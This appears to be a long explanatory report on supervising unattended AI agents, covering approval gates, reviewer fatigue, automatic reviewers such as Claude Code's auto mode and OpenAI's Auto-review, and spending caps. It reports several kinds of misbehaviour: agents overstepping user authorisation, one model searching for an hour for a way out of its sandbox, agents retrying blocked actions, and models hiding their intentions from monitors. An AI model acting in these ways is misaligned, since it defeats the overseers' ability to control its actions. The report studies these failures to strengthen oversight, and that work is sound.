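### Gates on actions, plans, intervals and thresholds

Gating every action is the most thorough arrangement in theory, but it would produce 1,000 prompts on the engineer's run. Answering them at ten seconds each would take nearly three hours, and somebody would have to be awake for all eight hours. People faced with this tend to give up. The users in the file-damage reports who let everything through did so because they otherwise faced hundreds of prompts per session.

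She could instead approve a plan at ten in the evening, before she goes home. People do seem to read plans. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The comparison is a little unfair, because most prompts are for routine commands that deserve approval, and users may reject a plan only because they prefer another design. Still, a plan gives her something to disagree with. But it describes only intended actions. At ten o'clock the contents of the emails aren't known yet, so approving the plan can't replace approving the messages.

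Gates at fixed intervals, such as every hour, pause the run so that someone can review everything the agent has done since the last pause. They are useful for catching errors that no single action reveals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* argues that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself, and participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the permitted folder but did more than the task required. An hourly review might catch both kinds of error, but it comes too late to stop an email the agent has already sent.

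A threshold gate pauses the run only when an action exceeds some limit. IMDA gives the example of purchases above a certain amount, and suggests also pausing for atypical behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. Thresholds keep the number of approval requests low, but several smaller actions can together exceed the limit without triggering a pause. If any purchase over $100 needs approval, an agent can make ten $90 purchases without it, unless the gate adds them up.

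The engineer's run should combine these approaches so that she has only a handful of decisions to make. She approves the plan before leaving, the emails wait in a queue as one batch, and a colleague in another time zone could look at the code every few hours.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

An approval gate helps only if the person deciding notices the bad action. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people do. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew that the study was about coding and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if approved, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

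The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had caught.

These figures imply that auto mode and human review both caught the same 137 commands and both missed the same 110. If a person had reviewed everything auto mode let through, the total caught would have risen from 937 to 943, so a second check by a tired person would have added very little, at least for commands of this kind.

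The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many harmless prompts approve the next one out of habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* also names pressure to deliver as a cause, and warns against software that learns from past approvals, since it may treat approvals given out of exhaustion as signs of trust. People who click through quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, so part of the fall could be because the late group contained more testers who were careless from the start.

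With over a thousand testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way, but the setting raises doubts. Anthropic sells the product and published the results while making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. The testers weren't working on their own code and stood to lose nothing if a command deleted it, which probably made them less careful than an engineer with a live customer database. The experiment measured only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions.

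People did much better in the independent experiment on permission policies. Participants who decided on each action stopped about 60% of overreaching actions, approving 96 of 238. The study was short and about permissions, with seven such actions per person across 34 people, so participants had less time to tire and more reason to look closely. They also had to spot overreach, which differs from spotting a destructive command. The two figures suggest that the catch rate depends heavily on the circumstances, and that 13.6% is a poor guess for someone who sees only a few important requests.

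Anthropic's own advice fits this reading. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What a gate is worth

A rough rule for placing gates compares the loss that one prevents with the cost of the interruption:

$$\text{value of a gate} = q\,p\,D - w$$

Here *q* is the chance that the reviewer catches an error, *p* the chance that the action contains one, *D* the loss if the error goes through, and *w* the cost of waiting, including the reviewer's time and any good actions she refuses by mistake. If an action has a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, the expected loss is $100. With the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment, a gate on that action is worth $17 early in a session and $5 after 50 prompts, before subtracting *w*.

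Every gate therefore lowers the value of the ones after it. Suppose ten of the engineer's 1,000 actions have an expected loss of $100 each and the other 990 have an expected loss of ten cents each. If she gates only the ten, she prevents 17% of $1,000, or $170. If she gates all 1,000, nearly all the prompts come after the fiftieth, and she prevents about 5% of $1,099, or $55.

The same reasoning gives a test for adding another gate. If the catch rate falls evenly from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, each prompt lowers it by about 0.24 percentage points. An extra prompt before her ten important gates therefore adds $2.40 of expected loss. The new gate has to prevent more than that, so at a 17% catch rate it is worth adding only for an action with an expected loss of at least $14, even if waiting costs nothing.

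The figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured *q* for her, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them much. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the argument in general terms, comparing a reviewer who sees five requests with one who has reached the three-hundredth. It concludes that the safest number of requests is below the maximum, so software that sends more to a human can make the system less safe.

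A company can measure its own catch rate the way Anthropic did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting test items among the real requests, and giving reviewers a break, a different task or more training when they miss one. It also proposes "strategic friction", which makes a reviewer engage with a request before approving it. IMDA suggests tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. These numbers are cheaper to collect but harder to interpret, because a low override rate can mean either that the reviewer is asleep or that the agent is doing well. With a planted error, the right answer is known in advance. (The planted items are prompts too, so they use up some of the attention they measure.)

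### Should only irreversible actions need approval?

Kiro, which sells a coding agent, advises users to limit what an agent can reach and then gradually widen its access, "until the only things you gate are the actions you can't undo". This is good advice. If the engineer can restore the code in a minute, *D* is small, and asking her about each edit wastes attention she will need for the emails. Irreversible actions are also rare on most runs, so there are few requests to review. Her run has 200 emails, but she can approve them as one batch, with one text and one list of recipients.

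The proposal depends on recognising irreversible actions beforehand, which is difficult. A command that runs a script doesn't show what the script deletes. Deleting a database is reversible only if a good snapshot exists outside the agent's reach, and the command looks the same whether or not one exists. Codex always asks for approval before an outside tool call that the tool's maker has labelled destructive, which is sensible but depends on the maker having added the label. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in each prompt whether the action is recoverable, which would help the reviewer if the software can determine this.

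Not every irreversible action needs a gate. Posting a harmless reminder to a colleague can't be undone, but it hardly matters. A gate may be worthwhile even for a reversible action, since rewriting a whole repository on a mistaken assumption can waste a night's work. *D* should therefore be the loss that remains after rollback and compensation, plus the time and money spent carrying them out.

Where possible, it is more practical to gate the routes out of the sandbox than to classify each action. The engineer's run has only three: the mail service, the live database and the account that rents machines. If the agent works on copies of everything else, she doesn't need to know what each script does. IMDA recommends refusing by default any action that no existing rule covers, which treats the action as irreversible until someone has looked at it.

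### Human oversight under the EU AI Act and Singapore's framework

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding law, but it covers only high-risk systems and does not yet apply to them. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt with a button or something similar. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine proposes. Providers can specify some of these measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out.

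Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, but it doesn't require a person to approve each action. Its only fixed gate is for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum may be exempt.

High-risk systems include those for employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Their obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment has moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. From 2 December 2027, Article 14 would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not the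 engineer's agent, which restructures code and emails customers about it.

Singapore's framework is much closer to her situation, but it is voluntary. It covers any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them, and CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide. It was released on 22 January 2026 and revised in May, and it has no compliance date. IMDA recommends that organisations define when a person must approve an agent's actions, including when those actions are high-stakes or irreversible. Its examples of irreversible actions include permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications, so under this guidance the 200 emails would wait for the engineer's approval. IMDA also recommends training reviewers and auditing their decisions, and suggests that reviewers justify each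 decision on a high-risk action in writing.

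## Automatic reviewers that decide in a person's place

If the engineer holds back the 200 emails for her own approval, 800 actions remain, and she will be asleep for nearly all of them. The run may stall before midnight if every unusual command waits for her, but turning the checks off leaves nothing to stop a dangerous one. Anthropic and OpenAI have each built an automatic reviewer for this situation.

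*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that default permissions at OpenAI often made long background sessions impossible, so some people gave the agent full access and others wrote rules that allowed any command beginning with "python". The post says the agent shouldn't judge its own requests because OpenAI optimises it to finish the task, which encourages it to treat an approval as an obstacle, whereas a separate reviewer has only the approval to decide.

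### Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, Claude Code first checks a proposed action against the user's rules, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). It ignores rules broad enough to let any code run, because they would exempt the riskiest commands from review. Actions that only read files generally go ahead without review, as do most edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo through git. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. On the engineer's run, much of the code restructuring would skip review, but the reviewer would check the emails, the database change and the machine rentals.

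The reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the model reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second stage cut that to 0.4%, but it also released some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The reviewer's miss rate for overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, rose from 6.6% to 17%.

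The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Otherwise an agent could write that a deletion is safe because the user approved it earlier, and the reviewer might accept that. Anthropic also withholds the results of actions, since a web page or file may contain instructions planted to hijack the agent (prompt injection). A version that saw the explanations and results did worse on overeager actions. A version that saw only the actions missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

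A reviewer that doesn't see results can't tell where a detail came from. When the engineer's agent tries to email 200 addresses, a reviewer without the database query's output can't check whether they belong to the affected customers or whether the agent made some of them up.

A user can also set limits in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and the reviewer will enforce them. But the reviewer gets these limits by rereading the conversation at every check, so compaction can remove them, much as it removed Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

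After a refusal, Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. Three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, pause auto mode so that the user can decide. In March, a run with no user to ask ended at that point. By September, Anthropic had changed this so that the agent in such a run keeps working, but the refused action stays blocked.

The old rule was a poor fit for very long runs. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 0.4% of harmless actions, it reaches 20 refusals after about 5,000 actions, or 40 hours at the pace of the engineer's agent, so a run could end even though the agent had done nothing wrong. The new rule avoids this, but it lets an agent keep attempting dangerous actions until somebody checks on it.

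Claude Code blocks an action if the reviewer returns no verdict. In the current version, a few drastic deletions, such as wiping the user's home directory, don't go to the reviewer by default. Claude Code instead prompts the user in the terminal, and if nobody answers within two minutes, it blocks the command and continues the run. Non-interactive runs, which are the most likely to be unattended, don't start in auto mode unless the user selects it.

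### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex reviews fewer actions because it relies more on its sandbox. Only a request to cross the sandbox's boundary needs review, and a second Codex agent decides whether to grant it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that this changes only who answers the request and leaves the boundary itself unchanged.

OpenAI gives its reviewer much of what Anthropic withholds from its own. OpenAI's reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant actions with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, as long as it changes nothing. It therefore has more evidence for checking a request, but also more text that could mislead it.

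Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. With manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted somebody. Instead they went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

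At that rate, a nightly run of 1,000 actions would stop about once every three nights. According to the post, the ratios depend on the work and on how the user sets up the sandbox. The engineer's run would probably need more reviews, since all 200 of its emails have to leave the sandbox.

Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews. Because the second limit covers only recent reviews, a few mistaken refusals early in a long run don't count against the agent hours later. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry goes through the reviewer again, which takes the approval into account but may still refuse.

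### The published error rates

The two companies' spring evaluations are the most detailed figures either has published on its own reviewer.

| System | Actions judged | Sample size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Ordinary actions by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Auto mode | Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% missed |
| Auto mode | Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
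| Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox | Not given | 99.1% approved |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | Not given | 90.3% refused |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | Not given | 99.3% refused |

OpenAI's Auto-review missed about 10% of overeager actions in testing and Anthropic's auto mode missed 17%, but these rates aren't directly comparable because the tests used different material. Anthropic collected its 52 actions from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. OpenAI used synthetic cases, which can be easier or harder than real ones, and its definition of overeagerness covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Anthropic's sample is also small enough that the 95% interval around its figure runs from roughly 9% to 30%, which includes OpenAI's 10%.

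The rates of unnecessary refusals aren't directly comparable either. Auto-review turned down 0.9% of the requests it received, but this was 0.07% of all actions because most actions stayed inside the sandbox. A company can lower the second rate by enlarging the sandbox, without improving the reviewer.

The choice of test cases also affects results within one company. The 99.3% for prompt injections covers running hostile code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering, the share fell to 90.2%. They report that the reviewer let most of the extra cases through because it judged them too minor to block, and that researchers often agreed.

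Anthropic later compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Manual approval also did worse at every other level of severity tested.

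This is better evidence of what happens in practice than a laboratory test, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions more often involve systems where serious harm is possible.

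The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. If those systems often flag sessions in which auto mode has just blocked something, the blocked attempts enlarge the auto mode group without adding any harm. Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions, so outsiders can't calculate the margin of error.

A newer test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, ran both products on the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios in July, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with no reviewer, so nearly the whole gap comes from the underlying models. Auto-review cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by more than two thirds, from 19.03% with full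 access. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

Adversarial testers have found ways to get dangerous actions past both reviewers, and both companies have worked on fixes.

### Harm that the command doesn't show

An automatic reviewer, like a person, cannot always tell from a command's text what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which removes only old build files in one project but the source code and its history in another, because each project's build file determines what the command deletes.

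The researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked the agent to run also deleted or overwrote a protected file. Under auto mode, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without a reviewer. On 682 other tasks with a wider range of dangers, the rates were 14.8% and 19.7%.

The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer instead of Anthropic's, so these aren't its normal error rates. The runs without approval also used different agent software. But the underlying weakness doesn't depend on those choices, because a reviewer can't judge code it never receives.

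Wu and colleagues propose running the command before reviewing it. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot, runs the command in a sandbox with no network access, and gives a reviewer a short report of the effects. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the snapshot. Replacing auto mode's reviewer with Caper, using the same models, reduced harm on the hidden-damage tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%. The standalone version of Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

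The researchers designed both Caper and the 102 tasks, and they ran each task once, so an independent test might find a smaller benefit. The approach also suits files much better than emails. Once a trial run sends an email, it is too late to refuse it, and if the sandbox blocks the email instead, the reviewer gets little information beyond the draft itself.

According to the paper, most of these cases would never reach OpenAI's reviewer, because the damage happens inside the sandbox. Git or a snapshot can restore damaged project files, but a sandbox shouldn't contain anything the user couldn't recover.

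### Repeated attempts

A refusal stops one action, but the agent may try again in another way. If a reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions and the agent makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-(1-0.17)^3 \approx 0.43$$

or 43%. With ten attempts it is 84%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the agent repeats nearly the same command, the reviewer will probably make the same decision, and the chance stays closer to 17%. The chance comes nearer to the higher figure when the agent changes its method each time, as OpenAI's long-running internal model did when it spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox. Most agents respond to a refusal more sensibly, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases.

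Ending a run after three refusals in a row improves safety because it limits a persistent agent to three attempts, whereas one that can continue all night may make dozens. Anyone who leaves Claude Code running without a person to ask would benefit from adding such a stop, for instance a small program that counts refusals and ends the run.

### Whether delegated approval is still oversight

The best argument for an automatic reviewer is that, unlike Anthropic's paid testers, it doesn't tire. In the earlier example, the engineer's own reviews could prevent at most $170 of the $1,099 expected loss. An automatic reviewer that checked all 1,000 actions and caught 83% of the errors would prevent about $912.

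But that calculation assumes every error is one the reviewer can recognise. Auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. If the engineer asked for the emails and the template contains the wrong price, the action is authorised and looks harmless, so the reviewer will probably approve all 200.

In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the reviewer let a dangerous action through, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt. Under the current rules, a user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" (overwrite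 the history) isn't enough unless the user also names the branch.

A person might misread such a request too, but she could ask what it meant. She might also know things that aren't in the conversation, such as that a colleague is working on the same branch.

Neither company claims its reviewer can replace people everywhere. Anthropic calls its 17% miss rate an improvement for someone who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security or defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make its requests look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox. They recommend separate monitoring for such a model, including of its reasoning.

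Delegated approval also changes what an organisation can truthfully say about its controls. Hightower (2026) points out that a policy stating "the developer approves each action" stopped being true for teams that accepted auto mode as the default. Singapore's framework recommends that a person approve irreversible actions, and approval by an automatic reviewer doesn't meet that recommendation.

People still make decisions, but mostly before the run, when they set the rules and the limits of the sandbox. This counts as oversight only if they also check afterwards what the automatic reviewer permitted. Someone who switches on auto mode and never looks at its decisions is still responsible for what it approves.

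The customers in Vorwerck's account delegate selectively. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three sets of code changes ready for review in the morning. He still checks by hand when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. At Garner Health, a healthcare company, Evan Magnussen set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, because he doesn't want Claude to communicate with people for him. Anthropic chose these customers, so their experiences are weak evidence of how often such arrangements fail, but their exceptions are sensible. The engineer with the 200 emails could likewise let the reviewer handle the code and the test machines overnight and review the emails herself.

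## Spending caps on computing and on purchases

Even if an automatic reviewer checks every machine the engineer's agent rents, she can end up with a large bill, because each rental looks reasonable by itself. A spending cap applies to the total, so the software that enforces it counts what the run has used and refuses anything that would exceed the limit.

Alerts, rate limits and forecasts are easy to confuse with caps. An alert doesn't stop the run. A rate limit restricts how fast an agent can use a service, say to 50 requests a minute, but it sets no limit on total use, so an agent that stays under it can keep going for weeks. A forecast only estimates what a run will cost, and nothing happens when the run exceeds it.

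### What to count, and where

Model providers charge by the token for both the text a model reads and the text it writes. An enforced limit can apply to the resulting cost or to something easier to count.

| What the cap limits | Where the count happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The provider's billing system, or the agent's software with a price list | Charges that arrive late, prices that have changed |
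| Tokens | Usage figures that come back with each model response | Rented machines and other purchases |
| Running time | A clock in the software that runs the agent | Fast spending, machines left on after the run |
| Actions | The software that carries out tool calls | One very expensive action |
| Parallel agents | The program that starts them | How much each agent spends |

The engineer cares about money, but the software closest to the agent may not have the prices. *Concordat* (2026) describes a software library for agents that counts tokens and tool calls itself but relies on the application to supply dollar amounts. Token counts are an imperfect substitute for dollar amounts. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the text that tools returned to an agent raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to look for what was missing.

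A cap on the number of actions is a poor substitute for a cap on money. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, catalogued budget problems in agent software, including a monitoring component that sent up to two million tokens to a model in a single call. In Khan's own tests, tools that limited only the number of turns overshot badly, in the worst case by a factor of roughly 14. (The cap in that test was about half a cent, so a single call could use up much of it. On a $100 cap, one extra call would hardly show.)

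### Google's budgets and spend caps

Google Cloud's *Get started with the Cloud Billing Budget API* describes an ordinary budget as a way to set a spending target and notify people when costs go off track; it does not stop work. In July 2026 the company added a preview of "spend cap budgets", FinOps Weekly's *GCP Updates 2026-07-30* (2026) reports. These pause the service until the next budget period begins or an administrator lifts the cap, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*.

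In the preview, each cap covers one project and one service for a month. Google Cloud says the cap deletes no data and leaves other services running, so if the engineer caps her model usage, she keeps paying for any machines she rents through another service. A monthly cap has to be large enough for the whole month's work, and one run that goes wrong overnight can use all of it. If the run continues past midnight on the last day of the month, the cap resets and the agent can start using the next month's allowance.

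Billing data also arrives late. Google Cloud says cost details usually appear within a day but sometimes take longer, so a report the engineer opens at breakfast may show little of the night's spending. Spend caps use faster estimates, but they don't take effect instantly, and the customer pays for any excess. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* puts the delay at about ten minutes for the Gemini API, which lets other companies' software use Google's models. At $20 an hour, that delay adds about $3. PPC Land mentions a developer who reported charges growing by $200 in 20 minutes, and at that rate the delay would cost $100.

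Users have reported worse problems. *[WARNING] Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed* says that a Google research agent looped for nearly four days and processed over 26 million input tokens despite a spending cap. According to the post, the job billed nothing while it was looping, which would have left the cap with no recorded spending to act on. *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026) reports the opposite problem, in which the service refused requests for 15 hours although usage stood at ¥9,089. These are two individual complaints, so they don't show how often the caps fail. Still, a provider's cap works best as a backstop to a count kept by the calling software, which gets usage figures with each response.

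### Reserving money before each call

Even a running total that updates instantly fails if several agents check it at the same moment. Suppose ten agents share a cap of $100 and have already spent $95. Each agent's software checks the balance, finds $5 left and starts a call that costs $5. Every check is correct, but the ten calls together cost $50 and bring the total to $145.

Reservation prevents this by setting money aside before the call. The software works out the most the call could cost, *m*, and allows it only if

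$$S + R + m \le C$$

where *C* is the cap, *S* is the amount already spent and *R* is the amount reserved for calls still in progress. If the call can go ahead, the software immediately adds *m* to *R*. When the call ends, it removes *m* from *R* and adds the actual cost to *S*. In the example, one agent reserves the last $5 and the other nine have to wait or stop. The check and the reservation must happen as a single step, usually behind a lock that admits one agent at a time. Otherwise all ten could pass the check before any of them had reserved anything.

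The maximum cost of a model call depends on the length of the text sent and the limit set on the reply. At invented prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, a call that sends 100,000 tokens and allows a reply of up to 8,000 costs at most 42 cents. If the reply takes only 1,000 tokens, the call costs 31.5 cents and the other 10.5 cents become available again.

Simpler designs leave this step out. The code in a tutorial on freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, checks the limits before every call, which is better than checking afterwards, but it counts only what the run has already used. With the default limit of 15,000 tokens, a run that has used 14,000 can still start a call that needs 10,000.

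Khan tested parallel spending with three agents and a shared cap of 60 units, each unit worth a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units. Without a lock, all three calls went ahead in each of 30 trials, costing 69 units per trial. With a lock and reservation, one call went ahead and no trial exceeded the cap. The trials were almost identical because Khan had set the model to vary as little as possible, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often agents collide in practice. For a single agent, a four-line counter with the same cost estimates did as well as Khan's specialised library.

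The reservation in that experiment was 31 units, well above the real cost of 23. Two reservations wouldn't fit under the cap, but once the first call had settled, there was room for another. An agent whose reservation fails should therefore wait for the calls in progress to settle before it gives up.

Another approach gives each agent its own share of the budget. Concordat subtracts an agent's allowance from that of the agent that delegated the work, so the two can't spend the same money. But one agent may run out while another has money to spare. When Khan split 60 units three ways, each share was smaller than the reservation for one call, and nothing ran. The code that splits the budget can also have bugs. An early version of Concordat accepted negative allowances, so an agent could increase its own budget by giving another agent a negative one.

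Reservation makes a cap take effect early. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the real cost on average (median 2.5). In a live test with a five-cent cap, it stopped the run at just over four cents, with 22 of 40 tasks completed. Having the provider count the tokens beforehand makes the estimate nearly exact but adds about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call, or 16 to 29 minutes over 1,000 calls. Khan also warns that some providers bill for hidden reasoning that the limit on the reply doesn't cover. A reservation can then be too small, so the user also has to set the provider's limit on reasoning.

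If the connection drops during a call, the software may be unable to determine whether the provider charged for it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, releases the budget reserved for a call only when the call definitely never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it charges the maximum to the budget, so any mistake leaves part of the budget unused.

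### Hourly and total caps

A long unattended run needs both an hourly cap and a total cap. An hourly cap of $20 alone allows $160 over eight hours, and $1,240 from six on Friday evening to eight on Monday morning. With only a total cap, a fast loop could spend the full amount in the first ten minutes. If the limits are $20 an hour and $60 in total, even a loop that spends each hour's allowance at once takes about two hours to use up the money, which gives a person or a monitoring program some chance to notice.

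The cost per action also tends to rise as a run goes on. At each step an agent normally sends the model its whole context, so it pays for the early text again and again. If every step adds *a* tokens, the total sent over *n* steps is

$$a + 2a + \dots + na = \frac{a\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

If each step adds 500 tokens and resends everything before it, an agent sends about 640,000 tokens over 50 steps and about 250 million over 1,000, nearly 400 times as many tokens for 20 times as many steps. Bills rise more slowly than this because compaction limits how far the context grows and providers often charge less for text they have recently processed.

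Large contexts can make a run expensive even when the agents make few requests. *400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight*, a developer's account from May 2026, describes four agents that used about 400 million input tokens in some 15 hours, compared with 100 million on a normal heavy day. The agents made only 5,080 requests, fewer than six a minute, but the requests averaged about 79,000 input tokens each.

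### How high to set the cap

The cost of the same task can vary widely from one run to the next. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 500 programming problems to agents based on eight models, with four runs per problem. Runs on the same task differed by up to 30 times in total tokens, though on average the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

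*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a similar spread. Its typical geometric standard deviation was between 1.29 and 1.40, so about two thirds of runs cost within that factor of the median. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the spread is at the larger figure, a cap at 1.5 times the median would cut off about 11% of ordinary runs. A cap at twice the median would cut off about 2%, and one at three times the median fewer than one in 1,000. Under the same assumptions, the most expensive of four runs would cost about twice as much as the cheapest, in line with Bai and colleagues' average. A 30-fold gap would be practically impossible, so the worst runs must have some other cause, such as a loop. A cap at three times the median would stop those runs and leave nearly all the others alone.

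Finding the typical cost takes several trial runs. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), which repeated each task ten times, warns that a difference of around 10% on one task may be noise. The engineer would also have to measure again after switching agent software, since *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites a 2.5-fold difference in cost between agent programs using the same model. Asking the agent for an estimate is less reliable. In Bai and colleagues' tests, models' predictions of their own token use were systematically too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use.

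*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that the spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost, and that rewording the task didn't reduce it. There was no sign that good and bad luck average out on larger jobs, which would let them have a smaller margin relative to their cost. The margin should therefore be a multiple of the expected cost, however large the job.

Stopping an expensive run usually wastes less good work than its cost would lead one to expect. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy often peaked at intermediate cost, while agents in the expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. The models also used more tokens on problems that none of them could solve, perhaps because they could not reliably detect when a task was hopeless.

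### The $47,000 loop

In the best-known story of a runaway agent, a loop ran for eleven days and reportedly cost $47,000. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces the story to a Medium post that the outlet Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. Rapid Flow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* identifies the post's author as an engineer named Teja Kusireddy. The later versions offer no independent evidence for this first-hand account.

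ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* gives the most detail. GetOnStack had four agents researching market data. One agent asked another for help, the other asked for clarification, and neither had any way to end the exchange. The weekly bills were $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658, a little over half of $47,000. Anhaia says the team found out from the monthly invoice, but Rapid Flow Automation says they found out from a dashboard. ZenML notes that GetOnStack was promoting a product meant to prevent such failures.

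The $47,000 figure is therefore unverified, and it is well above the largest loss in Khan's catalogue, about $2,150. Khan collected 63 confirmed overruns from public reports on 21 software projects. In one of the overruns, a Claude Code user lost $235 in four days to a loop involving compaction. Larger losses may never appear in public reports, so the comparison doesn't disprove the story. The catalogue also doesn't show how common overruns are, because Khan went looking for them.

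The loop is plausible, and a spending cap would have limited the bill whatever the loop really cost. If GetOnStack had set a weekly cap at three times the first week's bill, or $381, the agents would have stopped during the second week. Even if the team had ignored the stop and let the cap reset each week, the four weeks would have cost at most $1,270. A limit on consecutive messages between the same two agents would probably have ended the loop within minutes.

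### Purchases while the buyer is away

Token counts don't measure what an agent spends on things other than model usage. A virtual card, a card number issued for a limited purpose, can limit these purchases. Depending on the issuer, it can restrict the size of each payment, the total and the permitted sellers. The issuer checks these limits when the seller requests payment, so the agent can't avoid them by writing its own script.

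A limit on each payment, like an approval threshold, needs a cap on total spending as well, because small purchases add up. A list of permitted sellers helps prevent fraud but does less to prevent bad purchases, since a large marketplace sells almost everything. Subscriptions need particular care because a $10 purchase may renew every month. A card that closes after one payment blocks the renewal charges, though the buyer may still owe the money.

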